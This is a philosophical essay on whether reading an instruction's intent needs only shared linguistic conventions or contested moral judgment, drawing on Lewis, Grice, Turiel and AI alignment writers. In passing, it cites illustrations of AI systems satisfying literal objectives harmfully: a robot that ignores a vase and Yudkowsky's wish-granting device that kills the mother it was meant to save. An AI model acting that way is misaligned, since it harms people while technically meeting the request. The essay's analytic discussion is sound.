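# Whether the norms for reading an instruction are shared conventions or contested ethics

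## The claim that reading intent needs only shared conventions

In AI alignment research, instruction-following is the aim of building an AI system that does what its principal means by an instruction. The principal is the person or body whose instructions the system should follow. Researchers contrast this with value alignment, the aim of building a system that acts on human values directly and would do the right thing without being told to. Instruction-following seems more modest, and much of its appeal is that engineers would seemingly not have to settle what is good before building something useful. Critics argue that nobody can work out what a person means without making moral judgments, so interpreting instructions still involves ethics. One answer is that a reader needs only the shared conventions of a language and a community, which anyone can learn and which are neutral in moral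 disputes.

Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant, "Shortlist five good applicants from these 200 by Friday, and keep it fair." A competent human assistant would probably start work without asking anything. Yet the manager has not said whether the assistant may call referees, what to do with the other 195 applications, how to handle someone who applied twice, or even that the five should still want the job. "Good" and "fair" are also evaluative words, so applying them requires a value judgment, and the manager has not said whose. To get from the sentence to a list of names, the assistant needs interpretive norms, which are standards for deciding what a speaker meant by given words in a given setting.

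AI companies are pursuing both instruction-following and value alignment. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, has defended instruction-following in a series of posts. In *My research agenda and work*, Herd (2026) described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as leaning towards it, with large exceptions for requests that their models must refuse. He thought Anthropic was undecided, because the constitution it wrote for its Claude models seemed to him to aim mainly at value alignment while ranking human control first.

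### Why no instruction is complete

Economists and lawyers know the problem from contracts. An ideal contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody writes such contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons. The parties cannot foresee everything, and thinking and drafting cost money. Some circumstances are impossible for a court to verify or for a drafter to describe without ambiguity. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate or expect a court to fill it later with better information. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

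The same holds, they argued, for a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. They took an example from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and when its owners put it to real use, a vase stands in the way. The robot earns points for boxes and loses none for vases, so it ignores the vase. A human mover whose contract has the same wording walks around it, because her contract also has implied terms, which she infers from the law and customs around her. She expects a duty not to break things, but no duty to finish the job if her employer locks her out. Both parties can rely on these terms when they sign because an outside process will fill the gaps, one "that they can expect to be neutral".

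*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary, and an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself. In the paper's running example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a plain retry would charge the customer twice. The paper also tests eight frontier models on 64 tasks with similar gaps, where an agent could find every missing requirement in the files or by running experiments. The models' success rates were 53 to 67 points lower with the partial instruction than with the full specification.

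Everyone agrees that a customer should pay once, so none of this involves a moral dispute. The agent lacks a fact that is in a log. The problem is not quite one of reading the user's meaning either, since the user did not know that the payments were going through. At least in software, then, an agent can close much of the gap between the words and the task by checking the facts, and the argument about ethics concerns what remains after that.

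Some ambiguities also disappear at that stage. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context do not together determine one intended course of action. By that definition, the manager's request might be well specified in a company with a detailed hiring procedure, while the same words might be underspecified in a company without one.

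### The relocation objection

The critics' argument goes back at least to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. He imagined a device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner specifies that she should get as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added condition leaves another gap, and the conditions soon require judgments that nobody would have thought part of the wish, such as whether saving her would justify the death of the family dog, the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every surviving copy of a fugue by Bach. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than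 an entire human morality".

The Outcome Pump does not take instructions in English, so the essay is not strictly about reading them, but it does make a claim about how people understand them. It says that a person who hears "get my mother out of the building" never considers blowing the building up, because the listener's own values, which the speaker happens to share, keep that plan from coming to mind. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky added that he had never claimed a superintelligent machine would fail to understand or predict human values; his point was how much such a machine would have to value. Evidence that an AI can predict what people want therefore does not answer his argument, because he grants that it can.

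In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) argued that developers will probably aim their first artificial general intelligence at following instructions, and that this may be the best realistic option despite its faults. Richard Juggins replied in the comments that people want a system that does what they mean, and that what they mean depends on what they value, so "perfect instruction-following may actually be equivalent to aligning to the Principal's values". A second reader agreed that "do what they say" implicitly includes "in a way that they would want", and therefore the whole difficulty of learning values, but rejected the equivalence. One person's words and conduct support several conflicting accounts of what that person values, as when a smoker keeps trying and failing to quit, and no policy satisfies all of them.

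This is the relocation objection, which holds that instruction-following moves moral questions into the reading of instructions rather than avoiding them. In the weaker form, Juggins asks only that the AI know and act on the principal's values. An assistant could in principle know everything its manager thinks about fairness without having a view on whether the manager is right. Yudkowsky's trade-offs suggest a stronger form, since most people who make a request have never considered what they would give up for it.

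Another version uses a regress argument. *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, a post of October 2025, starts from the fact that any instruction in a human language contains ambiguity. The AI can resolve it by its own judgment or ask, but the answer will contain more ambiguities, and the AI must still judge when to stop asking and act. The post calls this "interpretation all the way down". That conclusion seems too strong. People face the same regress every day and get out of it, because an answer usually narrows the range of readings, and any ambiguity left is harmless if every remaining reading leads to an acceptable shortlist. But the regress does show that the assistant needs some standard for what counts as clear enough, and further instructions alone cannot supply it.

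### What the defenders say

Herd's original answer, from 2024, was that an instruction-following system "just learns what you tend to mean by what you say", rather than your deeper desires. It can learn this by prediction, as language models do, and making it act on what it has understood is a separate engineering task. He compares the system to a good employee. If told to increase sales of one product, a good employee doesn't do it by reducing sales of another, and if told to set up a European division, they come back with plans before committing the budget.

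Herd (2024), in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, argued that an approximate understanding is good enough for intent alignment but not for value alignment. A principal can question, correct or shut down an instruction-following system, and so does not have to get it exactly right on the first try. One commenter thought the distinction was too sharp, because a system that does what you mean would, in the limit of added common sense, serve your deepest values.

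When Juggins pressed him in the 2025 thread, Herd conceded that reading instructions perfectly "would demand a perfect understanding of our values". But he maintained his claim about error, arguing that the principal can spell out the meaning at whatever length seems necessary, and that the AI can ask for clarification or follow a standing order to check before doing anything the principal might hate. In a reply to *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, he narrowed the aim further to a particular person's short-term intent, and agreed that long-term intent is mostly incoherent because people have so little of it.

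The concession is larger than it may look, because tolerance for error is only a reason to expect misreadings to do less harm. It has no bearing on whether reading an instruction involves moral judgment. If judging what is fair is a moral judgment, an assistant that gets it wrong and is corrected when it shows the manager its list has still made a moral mistake, though one that did little harm. To answer the relocation objection outright, a defender has to address the norms themselves.

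The AI researcher Rohin Shah came closer to doing so. He observed that we struggle to define or even know our values, yet we learn our society's norms rather well. Children learn not to litter, not to take other people's things and what not to say in public. These norms mostly rule things out, they belong to groups rather than individuals, and people follow them in public, so there are plenty of examples to learn from. Shah thought that a system which inferred and followed them might avoid catastrophe without anyone having solved the problem of values.

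Shah's norms, however, are norms of conduct, a wider class than norms of reading. "Do not litter," for example, does not tell anyone what a sentence means. Norms of conduct do enter into reading, as when the mover assumes that her contract covers the vase, but many of them are moral rules by any ordinary standard. A defender who borrows Shah's argument can claim that the norms are shared and learnable, but must still show that they are neutral.

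### The reply in four premises

Assembled from these materials, and stated more strongly than Herd or Shah states it, the convention reply rests on four premises:

1. Interpretive norms are conventions.
2. People share them widely.
3. They are morally neutral.
4. An AI system can learn them from data.

The conclusion is that an AI can work out what its principal means without taking a side on any contested moral question, meaning one on which informed, sincere people still disagree.

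A convention, as the philosopher David Lewis defined it, is a regularity people follow because others do, where another regularity would have served about as well. The first premise requires interpretive norms to be conventions in this sense. "By Friday" might or might not include Friday, and it matters little which, as long as the manager and the assistant read it the same way. But if people read "fair" as they do because they think it is the right way to treat applicants, they are not following a convention, and an assistant that copies their reading has adopted a moral opinion.

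Agreement on norms has to extend to particular cases. Nearly everyone accepts that a shortlist should be fair, but this helps the assistant very little. The second premise requires that competent speakers who know the office and have read the 200 applications would largely agree on which shortlists comply with the request. This group need not include everyone, but the assistant must know whose norms the manager was relying on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call human norms "highly variable and deeply contextual". In their example, the judgment about breaking a vase changes if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and changes again if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery.

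A morally neutral norm is one that a reader can apply without taking a side in a moral disagreement, even if the norm concerns a moral subject. The mover can avoid the vase by predicting what her community would punish, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can make such predictions whatever the content of the norms. This works while the community agrees. When it is divided, she will predict that some people will object whichever course she takes, and choosing one looks a lot like taking a side. The third premise therefore has to hold for disputed cases. The other premises don't establish it, because a moral code is still moral when a community shares it and a model learns it from text. A defender could argue for the weaker conclusion that reading intent requires only uncontested moral judgment, which would still let engineers avoid most of the philosophy.

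The fourth premise requires the system to learn more from the data than which phrases go together. It must learn the norms of reading, not the moral opinions of whoever wrote the text, and apply them to requests that nobody has made before. It must also keep up as the norms change. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) argues that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient, partly for this reason, and that AI systems should adapt as a society's norms shift. Herd's tolerance for error helps most here, because an assistant with an imperfect grasp of the norms can ask the manager what "fair" was supposed to cover, provided the manager had something in mind.

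## What a convention is and how it differs from a moral norm

The convention reply begins with the claim that interpretive norms are conventions. In everyday English, a convention can be a party gathering, a treaty or a rule of etiquette. Agreement explains language poorly, though many philosophers have thought of conventions as agreements. Bertrand Russell pointed out that nobody can imagine a parliament of elders who couldn't yet speak agreeing to call a cow a cow, because they would have needed a language for the debate. W. V. Quine went further and doubted that language rests on conventions in any useful sense. Lewis answered Quine in *Convention* (1969) by explaining how a convention can arise without anyone agreeing to it. His account is still arguably the standard one in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026).

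### Lewis's definition

In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off every local call after three minutes. The conversation could resume only if one person rang back while the other waited. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back. The opposite habit would have worked nearly as well, and so would a rule that the older person rang. Lewis called this kind of situation a coordination problem, because people's interests mostly coincide but there is more than one way to fit their actions together.

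He defined a convention as a regularity, R, in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. R is a convention if, whenever the situation arises:

1. everyone follows R;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. everyone wants any last holdout to conform to R, once the others do;
5. everyone would want the same for some rival regularity, R′, if the others were following that instead.

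Nobody can follow R and R′ at once. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In his final version, Lewis wrote "almost everyone" instead of "everyone" to allow for occasional exceptions. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary, and it matters most for what follows.

A two-person game shows why people keep to a convention. Suppose a manager asks an assistant for a shortlist "by Friday", and neither minds whether that includes Friday, as long as they read it the same way. Each gets a payoff of 1 if their readings match and 0 if they don't. In the table, the manager's payoff comes first.

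| | Assistant includes Friday | Assistant excludes Friday |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager includes Friday** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Manager excludes Friday** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability the assistant assigns to the manager including Friday. Including it has an expected payoff of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, and excluding it has an expected payoff of 1 − *p*. The assistant should therefore include Friday whenever *p* is greater than one half, and the manager can reason in the same way about the assistant. If most deadlines in the office have included Friday so far, each will put the probability that the other includes it well above one half. They will then read the next deadline the same way, which adds another precedent. This can happen without anyone deciding on a rule or thinking that including Friday is the better reading.

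The threshold is only one half because the two mistakes are equally bad. In another of Lewis's examples, one practice has a payoff of 3 if both people follow it, but −26 for a person who tries it alone. The alternative has a payoff of 1 with a match and 0 without. If *p* is the probability that the other person follows the risky practice, it is worth choosing only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* must exceed 0.9. Suppose the manager says "clear out last year's applications", which could mean deleting them or moving them to an archive. Deleting files that the manager wanted to keep is the worse mistake, so the assistant should be much surer that the manager meant deletion before acting on that reading. The payoffs therefore supply part of the standard for when a request is clear enough to act on, but the assistant also has to know how bad the manager would find each mistake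 and, if the loss would fall on the applicants, how much their losses count.

### When a convention favours one side

Few working practices suit everyone equally. The manager might prefer to have the shortlist on Thursday night, and the assistant might prefer the extra day, but both still care most about reading the deadline the same way.

| | Assistant includes Friday | Assistant excludes Friday |
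|---|---|---|
| **Manager includes Friday** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Manager excludes Friday** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Either practice is stable. If the office excludes Friday, an assistant who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, and a manager who switches alone drops from 2 to 0. But the thresholds have moved. The manager, whom this practice favours, does better by excluding Friday once the chance that the assistant does so exceeds one third. The assistant does better by excluding it only once the chance that the manager does so exceeds two thirds.

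The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the same payoffs for two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants, and notes that neither stable outcome is fair. If each friend chooses at random with equilibrium odds, they often miss each other, and each expects only two thirds of a point. If both follow a single coin toss, they always meet, and each expects one and a half points. A coin toss, or taking turns, would do the same for the manager and the assistant. The assistant therefore has a real complaint against an office that always excludes Friday, since an even-handed arrangement would not lower their combined payoff. In the meantime, the assistant still has a good reason to deliver on Thursday.

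Lewis might not have called this practice a convention. He allowed some conflict of interest, but he wanted the differences between people's payoffs in any one outcome to be small compared with the differences between outcomes. In his own example with unequal payoffs, the largest difference is 0.5 within an outcome and 1.5 between outcomes. Here they are 1 and 2, and he gave no cut-off. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, drop the requirement and hold that conventions can exist even where people disagree about which one they prefer. Their broader usage seems better for language and office life.

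On that usage, a convention can be shared, stable and still open to moral objection. The convention reply can largely accommodate this. An assistant who knows that the office takes "by Friday" to exclude Friday can meet the deadline without having any view on whether the practice is fair, so applying the norm is still morally neutral, which is what matters here. But if half the staff have started to include Friday in protest, precedent no longer settles what "by Friday" means, and an assistant who picks a reading has taken a side in a dispute about fairness. Asking the manager would settle the meaning for this deadline.

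Gillian Hadfield's work on shared normative systems, some of it with the political scientist Barry Weingast, applies a similar structure to law. Someone who wants cheats punished may be unwilling to shun or sue one alone, because doing so is a burden and works only if others join in. Would-be punishers therefore need a shared way to classify conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. They may support a classification they would have drawn differently themselves, because they prefer a shared one to none. This allows people to share a normative system without sharing the moral views behind any particular rule.

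### Words, requests and the maxims of conversation

Word meanings fit Lewis's definition well. In his foreword to *Convention*, Quine observed that the syllable "big" could just as well have meant "small". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* explains that, on Lewis's theory, a language is a function that assigns meanings to sentences, and a community speaks it when its members follow that function by convention. In *David Lewis on Convention*, Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone illustrate the idea with Paul Revere, who watched a church tower in Boston for news of a British attack. One lantern meant that the soldiers were coming by land, and two meant by sea. The reverse code would have worked just as well if Revere and the man with the lanterns had both used it.

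Some parts of language don't fit Lewis's definition of a convention. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky think that all human languages share certain features because of how the mind works, and a feature with no humanly possible alternative fails Lewis's fifth clause. People also improvise meanings. If a manager who had an excellent colleague called Priya says "find me another Priya", the manager is giving the name a new meaning, and the assistant will probably understand it at once. Lepore and Stone describe improvised meaning as coordinated but not conventional, because no established practice links the words to what the speaker means.

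They also point out that Lewis's simple signals do not separate information from instructions. One lantern could mean either "they are coming by land" or "defend the land route". Similarly, "There's a bug on your back!" and "Swat the bug!" suit the same occasion and call for the same response, but differ in meaning. What speakers and hearers expect of each other is not enough to distinguish them, so Lewis looked for the difference in how sentences get their meanings from their parts.

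Requests in the form of questions are harder to classify. "Can you pass the salt?" is on its face a question about ability, but people normally use it to ask for the salt. In a summary of their book *Imagination and Convention* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2016), Lepore and Stone argue that the language itself gives a similar sentence, "Can I have the French toast please?", two readings. On one, the speaker only asks whether the toast is available. On the other, the speaker also expresses a wish to have it if the answer is yes. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that English has a convention of using such questions to make requests, but denies that this makes the sentence ambiguous. Simons and Zollman (2019), in *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts*, also explain indirect requests through a notion of convention based on Lewis's.

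But Lepore and Stone themselves raise the possibility that "Can you pass the salt?" is only a routine. A family may sit in the same chairs every evening out of habit, though nobody would mind if they all moved. That isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because nobody prefers conformity. The salt request could be similar, since a guest who asks "Could the salt come this way?" will get it just as quickly. Whether it is a convention or a habit matters little for the convention reply, because a listener can recognise the request without any moral opinion in either case.

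The British philosopher H. P. Grice studied implicature, which is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal content of the words. He thought that people in conversation generally expect each other to follow a few maxims: give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy post, but says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. The reader reasons that the teacher must know more than this, that the teacher knows the reader wants more, and that someone unwilling to help would not have written at all. The most likely explanation is that the teacher thinks the pupil is bad at philosophy and does not want to say so in writing. *On Imagination and Convention* (2017) explains that Grice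 thought hearers could work out such messages from the literal meaning together with the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, with knowledge of the language playing only a modest part.

The maxims are conventions only if some rival regularity would have served about as well, and it's hard to think of one. A community whose members usually answered questions with irrelevant remarks would communicate badly. If they always said the opposite of what they believed, they would in effect have a different language, in which "yes" meant no. Grice thought the maxims were reasonable to follow given what people want from talking to each other, not a practice that merely happened to catch on. Local custom may still settle how much information counts as enough.

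Lepore and Stone attribute to convention much of what Grice attributed to reasoning. Most people who read "Oil prices doubled and demand for consumer goods plunged" understand that the plunge came after the doubling, though the sentence doesn't state this explicitly. A follower of Grice would derive the order from the maxim of clarity, since an orderly speaker tells events in order. Lepore and Stone derive it from a rule of English about how a past-tense verb gets its time from what comes before it. Similarly, "Well, it looked red", said with a certain intonation, suggests that the thing wasn't red, and they think the intonation itself carries that meaning. In their view, Gricean explanations tend to find a plausible reason for the right reading after the fact, without showing which rules made that reading available.

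Lepore and Stone's argument is persuasive for tense and intonation. It works less well for the reference letter, because no rule of English connects good attendance with being bad at philosophy. They treat hints as invitations to think something through, with no fixed message to recover, but a hiring committee that reads such a letter seems to recover a fairly definite one. In the same issue of the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, Daniel Harris argued that Lepore and Stone could be right about many of their examples, but that it wouldn't follow that all communication is conventional.

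The first premise of the convention reply is therefore too strong, since some interpretive norms are not conventions. On balance this helps the reply, because being relevant and saying enough are part of cooperating sensibly, and a listener who relies on them takes no side in any moral dispute. Even the maxim of truthfulness, which corresponds to a moral rule against lying, only requires the listener to expect honesty. A defender can restate the premise to say that people interpret each other by convention and by the ordinary demands of cooperation.

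The restated premise doesn't cover the content of some requests. When a manager asks for a shortlist and adds "keep it fair", the assistant can infer from the maxims that the extra words had a point, and from convention that the English word "fair" concerns how people are treated. But it can't infer from either whether an internal candidate with a weaker record should get a place. For that it needs norms about how to treat applicants, and the question is whether these are also conventions.

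### Telling conventions from moral norms

Blame is a poor guide to whether a rule is a convention or a norm, because people disapprove of those who break either. Lewis expected this of conventions, since anyone who breaks one acts against other people's preferences and usually their own. Southwood and Eriksson still think it is a mistake to treat conventions and norms as the same thing. For them, a norm is a rule that enough members of a group accept, in the sense that they are ready to criticise people who break it and regard such criticism as justified. Unlike a convention, a norm doesn't require people to behave in a certain way or to want to do so if others do. A group can accept a rule against lying while many of its members lie, and people can accept a rule that they would much rather not follow. Southwood and Eriksson also think the function of conventions is to help people coordinate,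 while that of norms is to make people accountable to one another.

Their distinction separates conventions from accepted rules of every kind, including rules of etiquette. The psychologist Elliot Turiel looked for what sets moral rules apart. Starting in the 1970s, he and his colleagues described a misdeed to people, often children, and asked whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it. For example, they might ask a child whether it would be all right for a pupil to pull another's hair, or to talk in class without being called on, if the teacher said the school had no rule about it. They also asked how serious the act was, whether it would be wrong in other places, and why.

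*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) recounts how the answers in early studies fell into two clusters. People judged hair-pulling serious and wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher said, because it harmed the victim. They judged talking out of turn less serious, and wrong only where a rule forbade it. Researchers found this pattern in children as young as three and a half, and in adults of many nationalities and religions.

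Turiel's question applies well to instructions, because an instruction-following system has an authority, its principal. If the manager announced that "by Friday" meant Thursday night, it would be right to deliver on Thursday. If the manager announced that it was fine to throw out applicants with foreign surnames, most people would still think it wrong. A principal can change a convention of reading by saying so. The assistant would learn what the manager wanted from the announcement about surnames, but the practice would still be unacceptable.

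Later work has made Turiel's two clusters look much less tidy. Some of it shows that people treat apparently harmless acts as moral offences. Haidt and his colleagues (1993), working in Brazil and the United States, found that poorer participants condemned someone who cleaned a toilet with the national flag in private. In traditional Arab villages in Israel, children gave most of the "moral" answers about calling a teacher by his first name. One defence is that the people who condemn such acts may not see them as harmless. Royzman (2011) reports that in an earlier study, beliefs about harm, broadly understood, predicted moral condemnation of spitting at the dinner table better than negative feelings did.

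Kelly and colleagues looked instead for harmful acts that people do not treat as moral offences in Turiel's sense. They noticed that researchers had asked almost entirely about playground harms, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. In an online survey, 1,635 adults each read one pair of short scenarios. In one pair, an officer on a cargo ship gives a drunken sailor five lashes, once 300 years ago, when nearly everyone approved of whipping, and once on an American ship in 2004. Other pairs compared slavery in ancient Greece and Rome with slavery in the American South, or varied whether an authority had permitted the harm. With this wider range of cases, the supposed moral pattern did not reliably appear.

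The survey asked whether it was "OK" for the officer to whip the sailor and how bad his behaviour was. Someone who judges the officer of 300 years ago less harshly may think that whipping was wrong then too, but that he was less to blame because everyone around him approved. The participants were also mostly American internet volunteers. Other psychologists criticised the argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly defended it in *On the Morality of Harm*. Even with the worry about blame, the study and the earlier dissent make it hard to believe that one question about authority can correctly classify every rule as moral or conventional.

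Suppose the assistant has to write to the 195 applicants who did not make the shortlist and must choose between first names and titles. For many people that's a matter of office style, but for someone raised like the children in those villages, the wrong choice may be a moral offence. Whether the norm is a convention depends on the person, so the assistant can't look up one answer that holds for everyone.

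In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood argues that moral and conventional judgments differ in their grounds. He finds serious difficulties with defining moral judgments by their form, such as whether they hold everywhere, or by their content, such as whether they concern harm. As a review in Jotwell explains, people ultimately base a conventional judgment on a social practice, whereas a practice can matter only indirectly to a moral judgment. For example, it is wrong to drive on the left in France because it endangers people, and the French practice matters only because it creates the danger.

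On Southwood's account, the same behaviour can express either a conventional or a moral judgment. Two offices might both remove names from applications before anyone reads them. In the first, the staff say "that's how we do it here", and would stop if the practice changed. In the second, they say that names bias readers and that applicants deserve better. An observer who saw only the edited forms could not tell the offices apart, but if a new manager dropped the practice, the staff in the first office would accept the change and those in the second would object.

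The same idea applies to the use of first names. Convention determines which form of address counts as respectful, but a person can believe on moral grounds that one should not be disrespectful. Several philosophers hold something like this about manners in general. The Blog of the APA's *Doing What's Done* (2025) cites Sarah Buss, who thinks good manners have an essential role in moral life, and Karen Stohr, who regards principles of manners as moral principles. If they are right, an assistant may need to know a convention to avoid a moral wrong. The convention reply is compatible with that, as long as people agree on the moral part.

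The standard for a fair shortlist can be part convention and part moral judgment. If an office interviews internal candidates because it always has, "keep it fair" partly refers to that practice, which the assistant can learn. But people who disagree about what is fair are often disagreeing about what applicants deserve. They don't think any rule would do as long as everyone followed it, and neither side would give way just because the other became the majority. Their standard of fairness meets neither Lewis's fourth clause nor his fifth, so it isn't a convention in his sense.

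### If moral norms are conventions too

A defender might reply that moral norms are conventions too, even when people sincerely believe otherwise. The fullest recent argument of this kind comes from researchers mostly at Google DeepMind. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) try to explain how people know what is appropriate, whether in dress, speech or the treatment of strangers, in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) develop the theory formally in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*.

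On this theory, a person is something like a language model. People mostly act by completing a pattern, in effect asking what someone like them does in circumstances like these. They don't usually calculate what would serve them best or reason about right and wrong. A convention is behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. The test for it is a thought experiment in which someone usually does *a* in a certain setting, and a fraction *f* of their relevant memories of people doing *a* is replaced with memories of people doing *b*. If *b* becomes more likely as *f* rises, the person is sensitive to convention in that setting.

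Norms depend on sanctions, which are words or actions that convey approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. Sanctions influence bystanders as well as their targets, because anyone who sees or hears of one learns what the group will not accept. Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative when a pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative, and that pattern is itself a convention among a large group of strangers. Their definition does not mention harm, justice or rights, so it applies in the same way to a norm against theft and a norm against shouting in a cinema.

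The theory has three strengths. It predicts that communities will differ in what they condemn, which fits the toilet flag and the teacher's first name better than Turiel's two clusters do. It offers an explanation of why people enforce norms confidently but struggle to give reasons for them. It also doesn't need the payoff tables that Lewis's approach requires, which theorists usually have to make up. Leibo and colleagues also point out that language models have changed older worries about gaps in instructions. In 2016, AI safety researchers thought it would be hard to make a cleaning robot throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. A language model can already identify which of these probably belongs to someone, and a user can simply tell it to act as a human janitor would.

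Leibo and colleagues use a broader notion of convention than Lewis's. It comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan and does not require that another regularity would have served about as well. They do hold that norms are largely arbitrary, in that different societies have opposite standards that work equally well. But a standard can work well for a society without being equally good for everybody in it. If the manager always gets 2 and the assistant always gets 1, the office runs smoothly, but the assistant still has something to complain about. Leibo and colleagues accept that a shared sense of what is appropriate can keep bad behaviour in place. To call that behaviour bad, they need some standard other than the prevailing norm, perhaps the welfare of the group.

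Even if morality is entirely conventional, the reply's first premise no longer helps show that interpretive norms are neutral. Calling them conventions was meant to distinguish them from ethics and so make their neutrality plausible. But if moral norms are conventions too, the premise is true of every norm an assistant could use, and being a convention is no evidence that a norm is neutral. People who disagree about abortion or affirmative action still disagree when a theorist describes them as promoting rival conventions, and that description doesn't give an assistant a way to stay out of the dispute.

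On this view, the assistant learns and applies a community's morality when it fills the gaps in an instruction. That is roughly the relocation objection, so this view would concede most of the critics' case. The defender can still make the useful point that this morality can be learned from what people do and say, without first finding a correct ethical theory, but that supports value alignment equally well. Leibo and colleagues are suspicious of alignment as a goal, and they are not trying to defend instruction-following. They think societies hold together through ways of managing lasting disagreement, and that trying to align everyone may end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

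The hardest cases for this view are people who reject a norm that everyone around them accepts. An officer 300 years ago might have refused to whip drunken sailors and said that the practice was wrong. Leibo and colleagues can explain much about him. His refusal is one weak precedent against many whippings. His fellow officers will disapprove, and nothing will change unless enough of them act together. He may also belong to a smaller community, such as a religious one, and be following its norms aboard ship. If he would refuse however many whippings he remembered, then by their definition he is not sensitive to convention in this matter.

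This doesn't settle whether the officer was right. The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that moral claims are true only relative to a society's conventions. On that view, the officer's claim was false by his navy's standards and is true by ours. But he knew that his navy didn't disapprove of whipping, so he must have meant that it should. Southwood's account describes him better, because he bases his judgment on something outside the practice he is criticising.

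We can read the theory of appropriateness more modestly, as an explanation of how people come to have their norms that leaves open whether any of them are justified. Leibo and colleagues encourage this to some extent, since they think such a theory should be judged by its usefulness and not as a description of how people really are. In the later paper, though, they argue that standards of good reasoning are themselves norms that vary between cultures. The officer's arguments would then count as good only by the standards of some community, and if his own did not recognise them, they would not count as good until a community did.

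The same difficulty can arise in an ordinary office. Suppose a firm has always favoured graduates of three universities, and everyone there thinks this is fair except a new manager. When she asks an assistant for a shortlist of applicants and says "keep it fair", she means, among other things, that it should stop favouring those graduates. An assistant that interprets "fair" by the firm's convention will send her the kind of shortlist she was trying to avoid.

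## How far speakers agree on what was meant

The new manager and her firm read "fair" differently. According to the second premise of the convention reply, such cases are unusual, and competent speakers who know the situation would mostly read a request the same way. People may disagree over "fair" because they hold different moral views, or because they understand the word differently, as they would with a non-moral word. To tell how much morality adds to the disagreement, we need to know how often people differ over non-moral terms such as "some", "finch" or "wind damage".

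Researchers have found that people do differ over such words, that they seldom realise it, and that typical cases cause much less trouble than odd ones. Only the first finding counts directly against the premise. People who don't notice their differences will overestimate how much they share, though they may still share a lot. And if the differences arise only in odd cases, an assistant can carry out most requests without encountering them.

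### What people infer from "some"

If a manager says that some of the applicants speak Spanish, the assistant will probably infer that not all of them do. This is an implicature, because "some" is literally true even if all of them do. Linguists call it a scalar inference, since "some" and "all" lie on a scale of strength. For years they concentrated on a few pairs of words and assumed that the rest worked the same way. Then van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues tested 43 pairs in *Scalar diversity* (2016). Participants read a statement such as "She is intelligent" and said whether they would conclude that the speaker thinks she is not brilliant.

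Linglib's *Scalar Diversity*, another researcher's reconstruction of the data, lists 25 participants in the first experiment and 29 in a second with more detailed sentences. The share who drew the inference ranged from 4% for the pair "content" and "happy" to 100% for "cheap" and "free", with "some" and "all" at 96%. The most important factor was whether the stronger word marked an end point. "Free" does, because nothing is cheaper, but "brilliant" doesn't. People drew the inference about 62% of the time when the stronger word marked an end point and 25% when it didn't. *Three factors in explaining scalar diversity* (2022) also found large differences between words, using 60 pairs.

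These figures mostly measure differences between words, not between people. If only 4% of people draw an inference, the 96% who don't draw it agree with each other. When a share *p* of people draw it, two people picked at random give the same answer with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 92% when *p* is 4%, and it reaches its minimum of 50% when *p* is one half.

In *Scales and inferences*, Orr, Ariel and Shetreet (2024) repeated the second experiment with 30 Americans and 44 items, and their rates closely matched the earlier ones (a correlation of 0.88). On 33 of the 44 items, more than 70% of participants gave the same answer. Averaged over all items, the formula gives about a 75% chance that two participants would agree. Participants split almost evenly over a few pairs, such as "warm" and "hot" or "good" and "perfect".

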